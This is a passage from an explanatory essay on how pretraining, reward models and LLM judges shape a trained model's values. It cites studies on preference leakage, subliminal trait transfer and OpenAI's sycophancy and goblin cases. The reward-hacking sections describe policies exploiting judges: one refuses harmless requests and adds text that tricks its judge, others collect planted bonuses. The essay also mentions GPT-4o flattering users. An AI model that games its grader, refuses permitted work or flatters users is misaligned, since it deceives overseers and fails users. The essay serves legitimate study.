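where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for R(y), which gives β log(M(y)/S(y)) + β log Z, and put the result into the objective. S cancels out, leaving

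β log Z − β Σ P(y)·log(P(y)/M(y))

Only the second part depends on P. It is β times another KL divergence, so the whole expression is highest when P equals M.

Comparing two responses, a and b, removes Z as well:

M(a)/M(b) = S(a)/S(b) × exp((R(a) − R(b))/β)

The first factor contains what S learned from B's pretraining and T's answers, and the second contains what R learned from C's pretraining and J's labels. Pretraining therefore contributes twice, through two models that may come from different companies.

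Suppose a prompt asks for the greatest thing ever, in one word, and the only possible answers are "Freedom" and "Love". One reward model scores "Freedom" 0.5 higher, another scores "Love" 0.5 higher, and β is 0.25. The table shows how often the trained policy answers "Freedom".

| Starting policy | Trained with the pro-"Freedom" reward model | Trained with the pro-"Love" reward model |
|---|---|---|
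| answers "Freedom" 20% of the time | 65% | 3% |
| answers "Freedom" 80% of the time | 97% | 35% |

In the top left cell, for example, the starting odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Training multiplies them by exp(0.5/0.25), about 7.4, which gives odds of 1.85 and a probability of 65%. The same reward model would raise the probability of "Freedom" from 20% to only 29% with β at 1, but to 97% with β at 0.1. If a lineage record names R but omits β, readers can't tell how much R's preferences could have influenced the trained model.

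*Direct Preference Optimization* notes that developers often start the reward model from the SFT checkpoint. B and C are then the same model, and a leaning from its pretraining can affect training twice in the same direction, as in the bottom left cell. Other pipelines mix model families. NVIDIA, for example, trained Nemotron 3 Super with a reward model built on Qwen3. DPO has no separate reward model, so there is no C, but a judge model that labelled the preference pairs still has its own base model.

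Because of the penalty, the best policy depends on B as well as R. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the formula as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, regardless of the starting model's probabilities. In the example, it would always answer "Freedom" or always answer "Love", depending only on R.

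Real training rarely reaches the formula's optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that an explicit penalty often makes little practical difference compared with stopping training early. The formula is useful for identifying which inputs matter, but it predicts M's exact answers poorly.

### The reward implied by two models

The formula also works backwards. Given any two models, it is possible to calculate a reward that would turn the first into the second:

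implicit reward(y) = β log(probability of y under model 2 / probability of y under model 1)

plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. In the top left cell of the example, "Freedom" rose from 20% to 65% and "Love" fell from 80% to 35%. The implicit rewards are about 0.29 and −0.21, which recovers the reward model's gap of 0.5.

An implicit reward measures the difference between two models, and it can be calculated even if they share no training history. A large value for "Freedom" therefore isn't evidence that anyone rewarded the word.

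Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used implicit rewards to compare Google's Gemma models with Meta's Llama models. The raw log-ratio was unusable because it is dominated by meaningless tokens that neither model would ever write. If one model gives such a token a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion, the log-ratio is about 6.9. The researchers therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. To test this weighted score, they fine-tuned a small Gemma model to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the score ranked all ten at the top.

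They then calculated which reward would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B, using the question about the greatest thing ever. Of more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with size.

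### What ten public reward models prefer

Christian and colleagues mainly asked whether reward models built on Gemma and Llama differ in the same way. They studied ten leading public reward models, four based on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. They classified the words using a dictionary compiled by psychologists for two broad kinds of concern, which are agency (individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends").

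The researchers wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. For each version, every reward model scored 263 dictionary words as one-word answers, and they ranked the words by score. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed.

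The reversal is important because a reward model might give high scores to certain words whatever the question. That may explain some of the study's other results. Using a second dictionary, the researchers found that Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, but for both the best thing and the worst thing, which is weak evidence that Llama-based models value authority.

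The effect size for agency and communion was 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations, which is a clear difference but leaves a lot of overlap. Llama-based models also don't prefer agency outright. When Christian and colleagues scored the whole vocabulary on the original question, the ten highest-scoring answers from Llama-based models included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. For Gemma-based models, the averages were 5 and 0.

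Public reward models with different base models also differ in size and training data. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while the Llama-based ones have 3 billion to 8 billion. One pair allows a fairer comparison because the same developer trained both models on the same preferences. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Freedom".

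The base models showed the same split. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 of the dictionary's nouns. Both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions with no post-training differed in the expected direction. This means the difference originated in pretraining, although it doesn't identify the text or training choices that produced it.

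### Can preference data overwrite the base?

To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same preference pairs with the same settings. With about 77,000 pairs from one public dataset, the two models' word rankings differed most at the start. The Gemma-based model gradually raised its scores for words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model did so for words such as "families". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, but they still differed.

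The researchers repeated the runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset. The source of the pairs had little effect, but it took roughly 100,000 of them to reduce the difference between Gemma and Llama.

That number isn't a general threshold. A reward model based on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and training on 100,000 pairs did not close the gap between it and the other two. In the 77,000-pair run, the gap seemed to grow. Published Gemma- and Llama-based reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs also showed a large gap. Their developers used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

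Christian and colleagues used LoRA for all of their own training runs, and full fine-tuning might erase more of the base model's influence. For now, a record of R should include C's exact version, the number of preference pairs and the training method, since all three could affect how much of C's influence remains.

The base model doesn't dominate every trait. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for sycophancy in *One Bias After Another*. They took questions where a model scored the correct answer highest, added a wrong suggestion from the user, and measured how often the model then favoured agreeing with the user.

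| Reward model | Base | Agreement with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 | Qwen3 8B | 24% |
| Skywork V2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 31% |
| Skywork V2 | Qwen3 0.6B | 43% |
| Allen Institute | Llama 3.1 8B | 58% |
| OpenAssistant | DeBERTa | 63% |

The first three models went through the same training pipeline. Switching the base from Qwen to Llama at the same size made a difference of 7 points, and changing the size of the Qwen model made a difference of 19. The two models built on Llama 3.1 8B were 27 points apart. For this trait, the developers' data and methods seem to matter more than the base model's family. The comparison is rough because each model was tested only on questions it could already answer.

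A reward model's preference can even come from an attempt to remove the opposite one. Fein and colleagues found that the older DeBERTa model favoured long answers to maths problems. The developers of the newer models had curated their data to prevent this, and several of those models penalised long answers, sometimes enough to prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. An investigator who traced this preference to the base model would miss its source in the curated data.

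### From the reward model to the policy

Christian and colleagues measured reward models, not the policies that developers train with them. They infer that the differences will appear in trained policies, and the formula makes that plausible, but they mostly tested one-word answers. A reward model that prefers "Freedom" to "Love" as a single word may have no consistent preference between two paragraphs of career advice. Some earlier work found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, but ordinary chat answers are much longer.

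The following experiments measured policies, but none of them changed only the reward model's base model and then tested the policy's values. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, varied the policy's base model. They trained Qwen and Llama models on two preference datasets, using either DPO or reinforcement learning, which gave eight combinations. They asked each model what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and estimated how much weight it gave to being informative and to being kind. The weights shifted most during the first quarter of training, but the base model had a more lasting effect than the dataset or the training method.

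This supports the first of the two routes, from B to M. It provides little evidence about the second, because every reinforcement learning run used the same reward model, the Llama-based ArmoRM. The design may also understate the effect of preference data, since ArmoRM supplied the scores in those runs whichever dataset the researchers chose.

Direct evidence shows that a reward model's starting point can affect the policy's skills, but this evidence doesn't cover values. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), researchers used 17 reward models to train policies from the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, and averaged each trained policy's scores on nine tests of ability. Most decent reward models worked about equally well. Policies scored much worse when the reward model had started from a different checkpoint than the policy, even if the reward model had an excellent score on the reward model benchmark.

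The mismatched reward models started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which has the same Llama 3.1 base as the Tulu policy. So a difference in post-training alone was enough to matter, and listing both as "Llama 3.1 8B" would hide it. Developers who follow the practical advice to match the reward model to the policy will also make B and C more alike, so any leaning from their shared pretraining can reach the trained model through both.

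In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) traced a value from preference labels to the trained policy. The model had to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They changed a growing share of the labels to favor the stereotypical recommendation, trained reward models on the labels, and used each reward model to select answers for fine-tuning. The more labels they changed, the more stereotypical the policies' recommendations became, including for films, which weren't in the training data.

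The bias largely disappeared between the labels and the policy when Gaebler and colleagues used a different kind of reward model, one that could only add up weighted scores for listed behaviours, such as overstating certainty. The list included treating people differently by group, but not which group benefits, so the reward model had little way to learn the stereotype. The same labels can therefore produce different policies, depending on what the reward model can represent.

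These results make it likely that C's leanings can reach M through R, but they don't demonstrate the full chain. They show that C's leanings survive in R and that R's leanings can reach a policy. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can pass through a judge's scores even when the responses have no visible connection to it. The missing experiment would train two reward models from different bases on the same labels, use each to train a copy of the same policy, and compare how the two policies answer ordinary questions.

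### Two habits that OpenAI traced to rewards

Developers can look for the source of a model's habit using evidence outsiders don't have, including the scores from the training run. OpenAI has published two such investigations, and the second is much more convincing.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) said the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these had weakened its main reward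 signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A new signal can have this effect even if the old one stays the same. Suppose the main signal, a reward model, scores a candid reply 0.4 above a flattering one, and users' ratings score the flattering one 0.6 higher. If training uses only the reward model, the candid reply wins by 0.4. If training averages the two signals with equal weight, the flattering reply wins by 0.1. The reward model's values stay the same, and the policy's behaviour changes because of the weights given to the signals. A lineage record would need to include those weights to explain the change.

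The explanation is plausible but not very specific. OpenAI called it an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It didn't report how much each one contributed, or the result of training without the new signal. Going back to the previous version removed the problem, but it also reversed every change at once. OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't test for sycophancy, so it couldn't compare sycophancy across versions as each change went in.

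The later case comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for the assistant, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent as elsewhere.

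OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning responses to the same tasks with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to responses with the words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. This suggests a loop in which a reward encourages a word, the model uses it more often, and its responses become training examples for a later model.

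OpenAI names one signal, shows that its scores favoured the habit, and describes how the habit could have spread. This account is far more specific than the one for GPT-4o, but it doesn't include a training run without the reward. Some shared cause might have made the words more common both with and without the Nerdy prompt, and OpenAI's figures don't show how much of the habit came from the reward and how much from recycled examples. OpenAI has since removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data, so a decline in later models wouldn't show how much each change contributed.

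Retiring the Nerdy personality reduced mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4, but this only removed the prompt that triggered them. GPT-5.5 users never had access to the personality, yet the model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause.

OpenAI also traced the habit only as far as the reward. It doesn't explain why a reward meant to encourage playful, nerdy language favored goblins in particular. Nor does it identify the model that produced the scores, or say whether it was a trained reward model or a prompted judge. If that model was built on a base model that already favored creatures, the base model would be an earlier source of the habit.

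## What does a judge pass on to the model it grades?

Unlike a trained reward model, a prompted judge needs no preference data of its own, so developers can use one at almost any point in a pipeline. Four positions are common.

| Position | What the judge decides | What reaches the model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling pairs | which response is chosen and which is rejected | the direction of each preference update |
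| Scoring rollouts | how the responses to a prompt compare | the direction and size of each reinforcement learning update |
| Filtering data | which examples stay | the text of the surviving examples |
| Evaluating the finished model | the reported score | nothing |

Only the first three positions change the model, but an evaluation can hide those changes. Suppose M has learned from J's labels to write in a style that J scores highly. If J also grades the finished model, the style raises M's score, and the developers can't tell from that score whether M is better or has only adapted to J.

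### Judges that favour their relatives' students

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave that name to a version of this problem in which a judge overrates a student because the judge is related to the student's teacher. They distinguish three kinds of relationship: the judge and the teacher can be the same model, one can descend from the other through fine-tuning or training on its outputs, or both can belong to the same model family.

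The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned copies of two pretrained models on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against each other on two public benchmarks. For teachers G and H, the bias towards G's student is

bias = (win rate from G − average win rate) / average win rate

where the average covers G's and H's verdicts on that same student. If G gives its student a 60% win rate and H gives it 40%, the average is 50% and the bias is 20%. The leakage score is the mean of the biases for G's and H's students.

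These are the scores for Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relationship between judge and teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| same model | 23.6% |
| teacher learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| same family and series | 8.9% |
| same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the second row, the judge is two steps back in the student's lineage, but the bias is almost as large as in the first row. Before choosing an evaluator, it therefore makes sense to check a model's earlier teachers as well as its immediate one.

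The score was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, even though each judged its own students. The score measures only how far two judges disagree, so it would show no leakage if both overrated the same style.

The judges weren't recognising their students, because their guesses about who wrote an answer were about as accurate as chance. But the students' answers did contain traces of the teacher, which a small trained classifier could identify 82.4% of the time. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits cut the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics.

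Li and colleagues also tried having the related model label preference pairs instead of writing answers. After DPO on those labels, the leakage score was only 5.2%. This suggests that a judge passes on less of its preferences to a student through labels than a teacher does through text.

Later studies have tried to separate this bias from real differences in quality, since a judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models, with no judge grading its own text. When the study compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen looked heavily biased and Yi looked neutral, largely because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. The study then held the answers fixed and changed the judge, as Li and colleagues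 had done. Every family received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the others.

Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. On average, judges gave each token of their own family's text about twice the probability they gave to tokens of other text. Adjusting for this difference reduced the effect by 61%, though the evidence is correlational. Swapping the order of the two answers also changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons.

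Judges can strongly favour answers from their own model family on a particular test. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that judges ranked their own family's medical answers 1.27 places higher than other judges did. Most judges favoured their own answers with or without explicit grading criteria, so vague instructions don't seem to be the cause.

The same problem affects anyone who uses a judge to measure M's traits. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured 40 personality traits with a Gemini annotator and then with a Claude one. Switching to Claude lowered the Gemini models' trait scores and raised the Claude models' scores, relative to GPT models. The average shifts were small, at 0.025 and 0.016, but an investigator could mistake such a shift for a faint inherited trait. It would be safer to repeat the measurement with a judge from a family outside M's known lineage.

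### What can a preference label carry?

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge's preference labels can carry a trait unrelated to the responses, as a teacher's numbers can in subliminal learning.

An unmodified copy of Qwen 2.5 7B continued lists of numbers, giving five responses to each prompt. A second copy, with a system prompt about loving a certain animal, was the judge. The researchers scored each response by how much the animal prompt changed its probability:

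score = log(probability with the animal prompt) − log(probability with a neutral prompt)

The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. The researchers trained one student on these pairs with DPO, a second on the same pairs with the labels reversed, and a control on pairs selected without the animal prompt. The first two students saw exactly the same text, so only the labels could make them differ. This table shows how their preference for the judge's animal changed relative to the control, in points on a multiple-choice test:

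| Judge's animal | Original labels | Reversed labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 13.3 |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 13.2 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 |

The labels clearly mattered for cats and lions, but the same judgments had a weaker effect when used as a filter. Fine-tuning the student on only the chosen responses raised its preference by 0.9 points for cats and 2.0 for lions.

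Magistrali and colleagues describe each label as a single bit of information. This slightly understates the judge's influence, because its scores also determined which two of the five responses formed the pair. With 20 possible ordered pairs, each selection can carry a little over four bits.

A bigger reservation is that judges don't normally work this way. Subtracting the neutral score removes most of what a judge would usually respond to and isolates the effect of the animal prompt. The researchers also tried a judge that read two responses and picked the one it preferred. When the system prompt was this judge's only source of bias, the effect was the reverse of the expected one on most questions, with students trained on the reversed labels preferring the judge's animal more than students trained on the original labels did. A judge that already had the trait in its weights gave mixed results.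 The experiment shows that labels can carry a hidden trait, but it doesn't show that labels from an ordinary judge do.

### A hidden preference in reinforcement learning scores

Keuntae Kim and Yong Suk Choi's *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) comes closer to normal practice. It used standard GRPO with one judge per run and took the judge's full score as the reward. The students, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or numbers. Any list that broke the format or named either of the two animals used in the study received the lowest reward in its group. In the main experiment, the judge was a copy of the student's starting model that had been prompted or fine-tuned to prefer one of the animals. It scored each list by the logarithm of the probability it gave to that list.

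A student's preferences drift during such training for reasons unrelated to the judge's animal, so Kim and Choi trained students in pairs. Both students in a pair started from the same weights and received the same prompts, but one had a judge that preferred sloths, for example, and the other had a judge that preferred lemurs. Let B be the average of log(probability of "sloth" / probability of "lemur") over 40 test items. The measure of transfer is

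S = ½ (change in B with the sloth judge − change in B with the lemur judge)

Pairing the two students cancels out any movement they share. This shared movement was 1.4 to 8.5 times as large as the effect, and would have hidden it without pairing.

Kim and Choi combined two students, two kinds of list, two ways of giving the judge its preference and six pairs of animals into 48 settings. They excluded two because the untrained student produced too few valid lists. They established transfer in 17 of the other 46 after correcting for the number of tests, and it was always towards the judge's animal. Six of the 17 used only numbers. Most settings had between 16 and 28 pairs of students and some had only eight, so the effect may also exist in settings where they didn't detect it.

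The shifts were small. An S of 0.035 means that the ratio of the two animals' probabilities in one student is e^0.07 times the ratio in the other, or about 7% higher. If one student were evenly split between sloths and lemurs, the other would be split about 51.7 to 48.3. Across the 17 settings, the difference in the ratio ranged from about 2% to 18%.

Kim and Choi explain the uneven results with a chain of four stages, any of which can fail.

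**Emission**, meaning that the judge's preference affects its scores, happened in 45 of the 46 settings. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and each animal prompt made them favour either larger or smaller numbers. Changing "love" to "hate" in the prompt mostly left the number bias in place, so the scores depended more on the mention of the animal than on the judge's attitude to it.

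**Absorption** means that rewarding those responses moves the student's own preference in the same direction. For the first update,

S ≈ η Σ d(c)·k(c)

where η is the learning rate and the sum covers all the student's responses. For a response c, d(c) is half the difference between the advantages that the two judges' scores give it, and k(c) measures how much making c more likely also raises B. Suppose d is 0.1 for one list and −0.1 for another. If k is 2 for the first and −1 for the second, the sum is 0.3, and the student moves towards sloths. If k is −2 and 1, the same judges push the student towards lemurs.

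**Transfer** means that these pushes add up over the 80 updates. They may not add up, because k changes as the student's weights change, and in some settings the push reversed direction during training.

**Behaviour** means that the shift changes the student's answers. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 settings, and the choice of animal changed in two. Neither change is significant after correcting for 12 tests. In another setting, transfer was twice as large as in one of those two, but the answers didn't change because the student answered with the capitalised form of the animal's name, which the transfer hadn't affected.

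To check that the judges' preferences caused the transfer, the researchers changed the reward in two settings, scoring each response with both judges and training both students on the average. This removed only the part of the score that depended on the animal. The transfer disappeared, although training still changed the students' outputs about as much overall.

Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any setting when the judge came from the other model family. These judges still scored lists according to their animal, but they favoured different lists. Kim and Choi also found no transfer with larger judges, even from the student's own family. A lineage record should therefore show whether a judge and the policy came from the same checkpoint, as it should for a teacher and student.

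The final experiment used traits that are closer to values. Some judges had prompts expressing a love of being rude, harsh or persuasive, and their paired judges had prompts expressing a love of being polite, gentle or neutral. At the end of training, six of 12 settings showed transfer, four towards the judge's trait and two away from it. In three settings, all with Qwen, the probabilities the student gave to descriptions of itself implied that its choices had shifted towards the judge's trait by at most one percentage point.

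This kind of influence is not a likely explanation of a strong trait in M, but it is worth ruling out. The experiments used very small models, and the judges scored text by its probability, not against a rubric. An audit could easily miss the effect, because only a few per cent of the score carried the animal preference.

### Preferences that anyone can measure

A judge's open preferences can affect a model far more. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared four language model judges with human researchers on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. When the variety of an answer's citations rose by one standard deviation, its chance of winning rose by 1.8 percentage points with the human judges and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the models. The same increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 points with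 the humans and by 12.8 points with a model judge called Skywork. Two other judges, Gemma and Qwen, strongly favoured longer answers, while Skywork barely did. Developers who replaced one of these judges with another would therefore reward different kinds of writing.

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) show how such differences reach a policy. They used reinforcement learning to train the same base model with five different judges, keeping the rubric and grading prompt fixed. The untrained model scored 0.257 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and the trained policies scored from 0.296 to 0.339. The choice of judge made about as much difference as whether the model was trained at all. One of the five judges also graded the test, so some of this spread could be preference leakage. Preference leakage can't explain the similar spread on a multiple-choice science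 test, where accuracy ranged from 0.345 to 0.406.

The policies also differed in response length, though the rubric didn't ask for longer responses. Responses averaged about 1,600 characters before training. They grew to about 3,000 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge and 4,700 with GPT-OSS-120B. Adding a length penalty to the reward from another judge, GPT-4o mini, kept responses near 1,800 characters without lowering the test score. An investigator could trace this verbosity to the judge fairly easily by measuring the judge's preference for long answers and then training with a different judge.

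### When a policy exploits a judge's mistakes

Judges also make errors, and reinforcement learning can turn a judge's occasional error into regular behavior in the model it grades. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, used those judges to train policies, and then had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results.

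Most policies trained with judges that scored answers without reasoning first eventually received the highest possible score from their own judge. GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the same policies rose at first, then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. The judges had agreed closely with GPT-OSS-120B on ordinary answers, but training led the policies to write answers unlike the ones used to measure that agreement.

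GPT-OSS-120B also gave very high scores to policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring, which made these judges appear to solve the problem. But when the researchers read the answers from the policy based on Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it refused harmless writing requests and added text that misled the judge into approving the refusals. The same policy beat a Gemini model in about 90% of creative writing comparisons on another benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

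*Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines reward hacking partly by a common test, which is whether a gap grows between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another family. A constant bias in either judge can't make the gap grow, so a growing gap is good evidence that a policy is exploiting its judge. The absence of a growing gap is weaker evidence that the policy isn't doing so, because one trick may fool both judges.

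Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what a judge's flaws cause by adding them deliberately. They gave responses a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, and tracked the score with and without the bonus. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to collect the bonus while the score without it stalled or fell. After training on medical questions, a policy trained without the bonus scored 47.4 on HealthBench, and one rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1. The two runs differed only in the bonus, so the flaw caused the drop. In the other two settings, the policies never exploited the flaw during training.

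A behaviour like this comes from the judge without being one of the judge's values. When a preference passes from J to M, tests can find it in both models, but when M learns to exploit J's error, it acquires a tendency that J may not have. GPT-OSS-120B gave high scores to needless refusals because it misread them, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it would refuse the same requests itself. One way to tell the two cases apart is to show J the behaviour without the misleading text. If J still approves, the behaviour probably reflects J's preferences.

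The policy is also part of the cause, because it can't exploit an error that it never triggers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which error a policy will exploit first from

exposure = responses per update × how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

Suppose J wrongly accepts one kind of empty answer 90% of the time and a second kind 60% of the time, and the policy produces the first kind in 0.5% of its responses and the second in 3%. With 256 responses per update, the first kind receives about 1.2 undeserved rewards and the second about 4.6. The policy should therefore exploit the second kind first, even though J is better at catching it.

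The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, while the pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six. The same judge led to different exploits when the starting policy changed. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns through fine-tuning because their small policy almost never produced them on its own. Exploitation happened only on hard prompts, where a wrongly accepted answer was often the only one in its group to earn a reward and so received a large advantage.

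In such a case, an investigator who looks for an ancestor with the same trait as M would wrongly clear J. Testing J on a standard set of answers could also miss J's error, since M may have found it with answers that no standard set contains. The most useful evidence would be M's rollouts from training, with the scores J gave them. Another judge could regrade them, but people should read some as well. Liu, Yu and colleagues inspected 100 of their policy's answers by hand and confirmed that it used its trick consistently.

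## Does it matter at which stage a source entered?

Judges can change a policy late in training. Several studies that follow models through post-training find that most of the models' values are already in place after SFT, but others find large changes later. Much of the disagreement seems to come from the content of the later data, the training method, and how hard the developers trained.

### Stances before and after preference optimisation

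In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion) and repeatedly tested them during training with 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The researchers measured how much the average probability of each stance changed during a training stage, and how soon it came close to its highest or lowest point.

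SFT changed stances a lot early in training. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and most of that change came in the first 9% of training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset of instructions and answers, barely changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

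The datasets lean the same way. Among examples related to the test topics, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. GPT-3.5 wrote WildChat's answers, and in a sample of 500 neutral ones, 62% were closer to refusals than to balanced discussions. An older OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's answers. The students may therefore have picked up their stances from the two teachers' habits, although nobody built either dataset to teach opinions. The datasets also have different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the teachers' effect.

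The researchers then continued training the models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used DPO, its variant SimPO, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model. They conclude that this stage changed the models' values very little, which understates some of their results. With UltraFeedback, support for action on climate change rose by 0.01 under DPO, but by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO.

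Where stances didn't change, it was probably because the chosen and rejected responses in these datasets usually take the same position and differ in style. If both responses agree about immigration, for example, DPO does little to change the model's view on it. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues had a Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. The table shows how much the probability of the chosen stance changed in the smaller Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

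| Method | Immigration, support chosen | Immigration, opposition chosen | Abortion, support chosen | Abortion, opposition chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |

So preference optimisation can override SFT when the paired responses differ on the value in question. The ranking of the three methods is less certain, because DPO's learning rate, which scales each change to the weights, was 20 times that of the other two. PPO also moved stances further when the researchers weakened its KL penalty.

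PPO had much larger effects after SFT on Alpaca. It raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54 when the chosen answers opposed them. Bhatia and colleagues report identical changes for the Alpaca-trained Llama and Qwen models, probably because of a copying error, so it isn't clear which model this figure describes. Still, the increase contradicts their general statement that PPO largely preserves what a model learned during SFT.

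### Gemini with and without the later stages

Google DeepMind made a similar comparison with much larger models in *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*. The team applied only SFT, using Gemini's own data mixture, to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and compared the results with the production models.

The tests covered choices in ethical dilemmas, awareness of being tested, refusals of harmless requests and unsafe answers to harmful ones. In a coding test, the models had to speed up a program without tampering with the script that timed it, and a judge counted how often they cheated. The team also ran the SFT-only and production models on 50,000 anonymised user prompts and had judges look for problem behaviours. Both kinds of model behaved much alike throughout. The coding result is the most surprising, because reinforcement learning is the stage that can directly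 reward cheating.

The team warns against applying this result to other model families and says it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. They credit pretraining and SFT together and did not measure how much each contributed. One reader suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak, which the comparison can't rule out.

The result also depends on what counts as SFT. If an earlier model trained with reinforcement learning wrote some of the answers in Gemini's SFT data, Gemini could pick up habits from that training by imitating those answers. In the comparison, the habits would then appear to come from SFT, even though they began in the earlier model's reinforcement learning.

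### What remains of the starting model

The bad-cake experiment by Murthy and colleagues looked further back, at what a model brings to preference training. The weights they estimated come from a psychological model of polite speech, in which a speaker chooses a remark with a probability that rises with

value of a remark = a × informativeness + b × kindness + c × impression

where a, b and c are the weights. The last term measures how well the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. A separate number, φ, describes that balance, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure informativeness. Each language model had eight possible remarks to choose from and a true opinion of one to five stars.

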